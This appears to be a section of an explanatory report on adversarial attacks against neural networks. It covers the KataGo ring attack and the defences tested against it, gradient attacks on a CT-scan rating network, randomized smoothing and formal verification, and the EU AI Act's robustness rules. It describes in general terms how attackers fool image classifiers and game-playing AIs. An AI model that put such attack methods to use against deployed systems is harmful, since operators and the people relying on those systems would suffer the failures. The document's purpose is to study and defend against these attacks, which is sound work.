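Small, calculated perturbations are also a poor model of attacks by criminals who have easier methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state agencies, using masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. NIST also describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than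 calculating perturbations. The operator of either system would learn very little about these attacks from robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255.

### Go programs and their defences

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a loss KataGo fails to predict. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand. It succeeded even though building a robust system seems easier in Go than in image recognition, since the best Go programs play far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves.

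*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that this attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although amateurs can easily beat the attacker. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions based on the attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network.

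The table shows how attackers trained against the finished defences performed. KataGo needs about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level, while the transformer needs about 32,768 to match top human players.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
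| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers took much less computation to train than the programs they beat. The one that won 91% of its games took 6% as much as its opponent, and the one that won 81% took less than 5%. All but the first used variants of the ring attack that people find about equally easy to defend against.

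The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that training a program against any fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much.

Interpolation theory doesn't directly explain these failures, because a sequence of legal moves isn't a small perturbation of an input. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes. But the ring attack kept working even after training included many examples of it, so missing data can't be the whole explanation.

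After those tests, KataGo released its first official version that supports transformers in July 2026 and began moving its self-play training to them in August. In the 2024 experiments, however, changing the architecture alone did not protect the transformer.

### A model that rates CT scans

Hospitals look for the lowest CT dose that still shows small lesions, to avoid exposing patients to unnecessary radiation. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network designed to help with this choice. Its training images came from scans, at eight doses, of a plastic block with cylindrical inserts 3 to 7 mm wide. Human observers had marked the position of any insert they saw and rated their confidence from 0 to 3, and the network learned to reproduce both judgements.

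The attacks used full knowledge of the network's weights. A one-step gradient attack altered the confidence rating for up to 75% of images with changes that people couldn't see. It succeeded less often against the position, about 25% of the time with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones. A slower attack, which searches for the smallest effective perturbation, succeeded about half the time on both tasks.

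Balli and colleagues then trained the network on new adversarial examples generated throughout training. The slower attack's success rate fell to 7% for the confidence rating, or 13% when training also covered attacks on the position. The network performed its normal task as well as before. This is a much better result than in Go, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks.

The ratings may also be easier to change than a diagnosis. The network produces a continuous score that is then divided into four levels, so a small change can move a score near a cutoff into a different level. The scans were also of a plastic block rather than a patient. To make such precise changes, an outsider would need access to the hospital's images and probably to the network. The experiment is therefore more useful for checking what the network relies on than for predicting attacks on hospitals.

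Models that combine images with text or other data are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. NIST reports that extra types of input don't seem to make a model more robust if it trains only on unaltered data. Altering one type of input can be enough to fool the model, and researchers have also built attacks that alter several at once. Adversarial training may require too much computation for such models as the number of combinations of input types grows.

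### What a defence can guarantee

Correcting labels helps only with fragility that comes from fitting wrong labels. A hospital that pays three radiologists to check every training image may get a more accurate network, but it shouldn't count this as protection against attackers. Early stopping or a penalty on large weights limits how much noise a network stores, but neither reliably removes the other causes of fragility. Adversarial training addresses fragility more directly, but researchers can measure the result only with the attacks they know.

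Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and let p be the share of all possible noisy copies that get this answer. If p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the noisy copies that get the majority answer from the rest. Moving the input straight towards that boundary by σ × Φ⁻¹(p) reduces the majority to exactly one half.

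With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.58. The true p is unknown, so the method estimates it from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. A larger radius requires stronger noise, which makes the images harder for the network to recognise.

These radii are small for large photographs. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by one step out of 255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.52. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, or a third of a step per value. With the same noise, their network labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of that design. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised the certified share at radius 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion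 model to remove the noise before classifying the image.

Sutton and colleagues argue that random noise is inefficient for certifying robustness, because finding a failure near a vulnerable input may take exponentially many samples. This is a sound objection to using noise to certify the original network. Smoothing guarantees only the majority answer across noisy copies, so an operator who certifies an image with 100,000 noisy copies and then runs the original network once has no guarantee about that network's answer.

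Formal verification can prove properties of the original network by analysing its calculations. NIST notes that industries such as avionics already use formal methods, but that their high cost mostly limits them to cases where regulations require them. The techniques would have to become much cheaper and handle much larger models before developers could use them on most networks.

### What the law requires

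Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must meet separate requirements for accidental faults and deliberate attacks, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 requires the systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience to outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples.

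*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction in the technical literature, where non-adversarial robustness often means coping with changes in the kind of data a system receives. A test with random noise could help show that a system meets paragraph 4, but it would be weak evidence that the system meets paragraph 5. The Act's article requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it doesn't set an attack radius, a minimum robust accuracy or a required test.

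These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Commission may limit some requirements for these products if other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

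Article 15 won't apply directly to AI in cars, aircraft or machinery, which have their own safety laws. The EU must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

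NIST's taxonomy is guidance and imposes no legal duties. It calls the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process", because most widely used methods have no security proof. It recommends testing models with attacks before deployment, since this can block many routes of attack and make the others require more resources than some attackers have. It also advises organisations that use models for high-stakes decisions to consider other measures.

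### When to deploy and when to hold back

The argument for deploying a fragile network is that the rest of the system can keep its errors from causing failures. For language models, NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce harmful output if attackers can reach it. The same approach works for classifiers. An operator can limit how many queries each user makes, watch for users probing the decision boundary, and prevent the network's output from triggering an action on its own. Tseng and colleagues trained their attackers against a fixed opponent, but a real operator could update the defence during an attack.

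These safeguards work only if the attack doesn't defeat them too. A second image network is a poor backup, because perturbations that fool one network often fool another. The same attack is less likely to defeat a different kind of sensor or a fixed limit on the radiation dose. Sending uncertain cases to a person helps against crude attacks, as it did with the phishing pages, but a calculated attack can make the network confident in the wrong answer.

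Operators have the most reason to limit a network's use where strangers control the input and a single wrong answer can cause irreversible harm. Good average performance offers little reassurance, since the Go programs were superhuman and still lost to opponents that amateurs could beat. A successful attack can also spread quickly if many sites run the same network. If no independent check can stop the network's action in time, the operator should leave the decision to a person or a simpler system until the network is guaranteed to withstand the changes an attacker could realistically make.

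The CT network is a better candidate for deployment. Its ratings are used to help choose a scanning protocol, and a medical physicist can check that protocol on new scans of the same plastic block before any patient receives the new dose.
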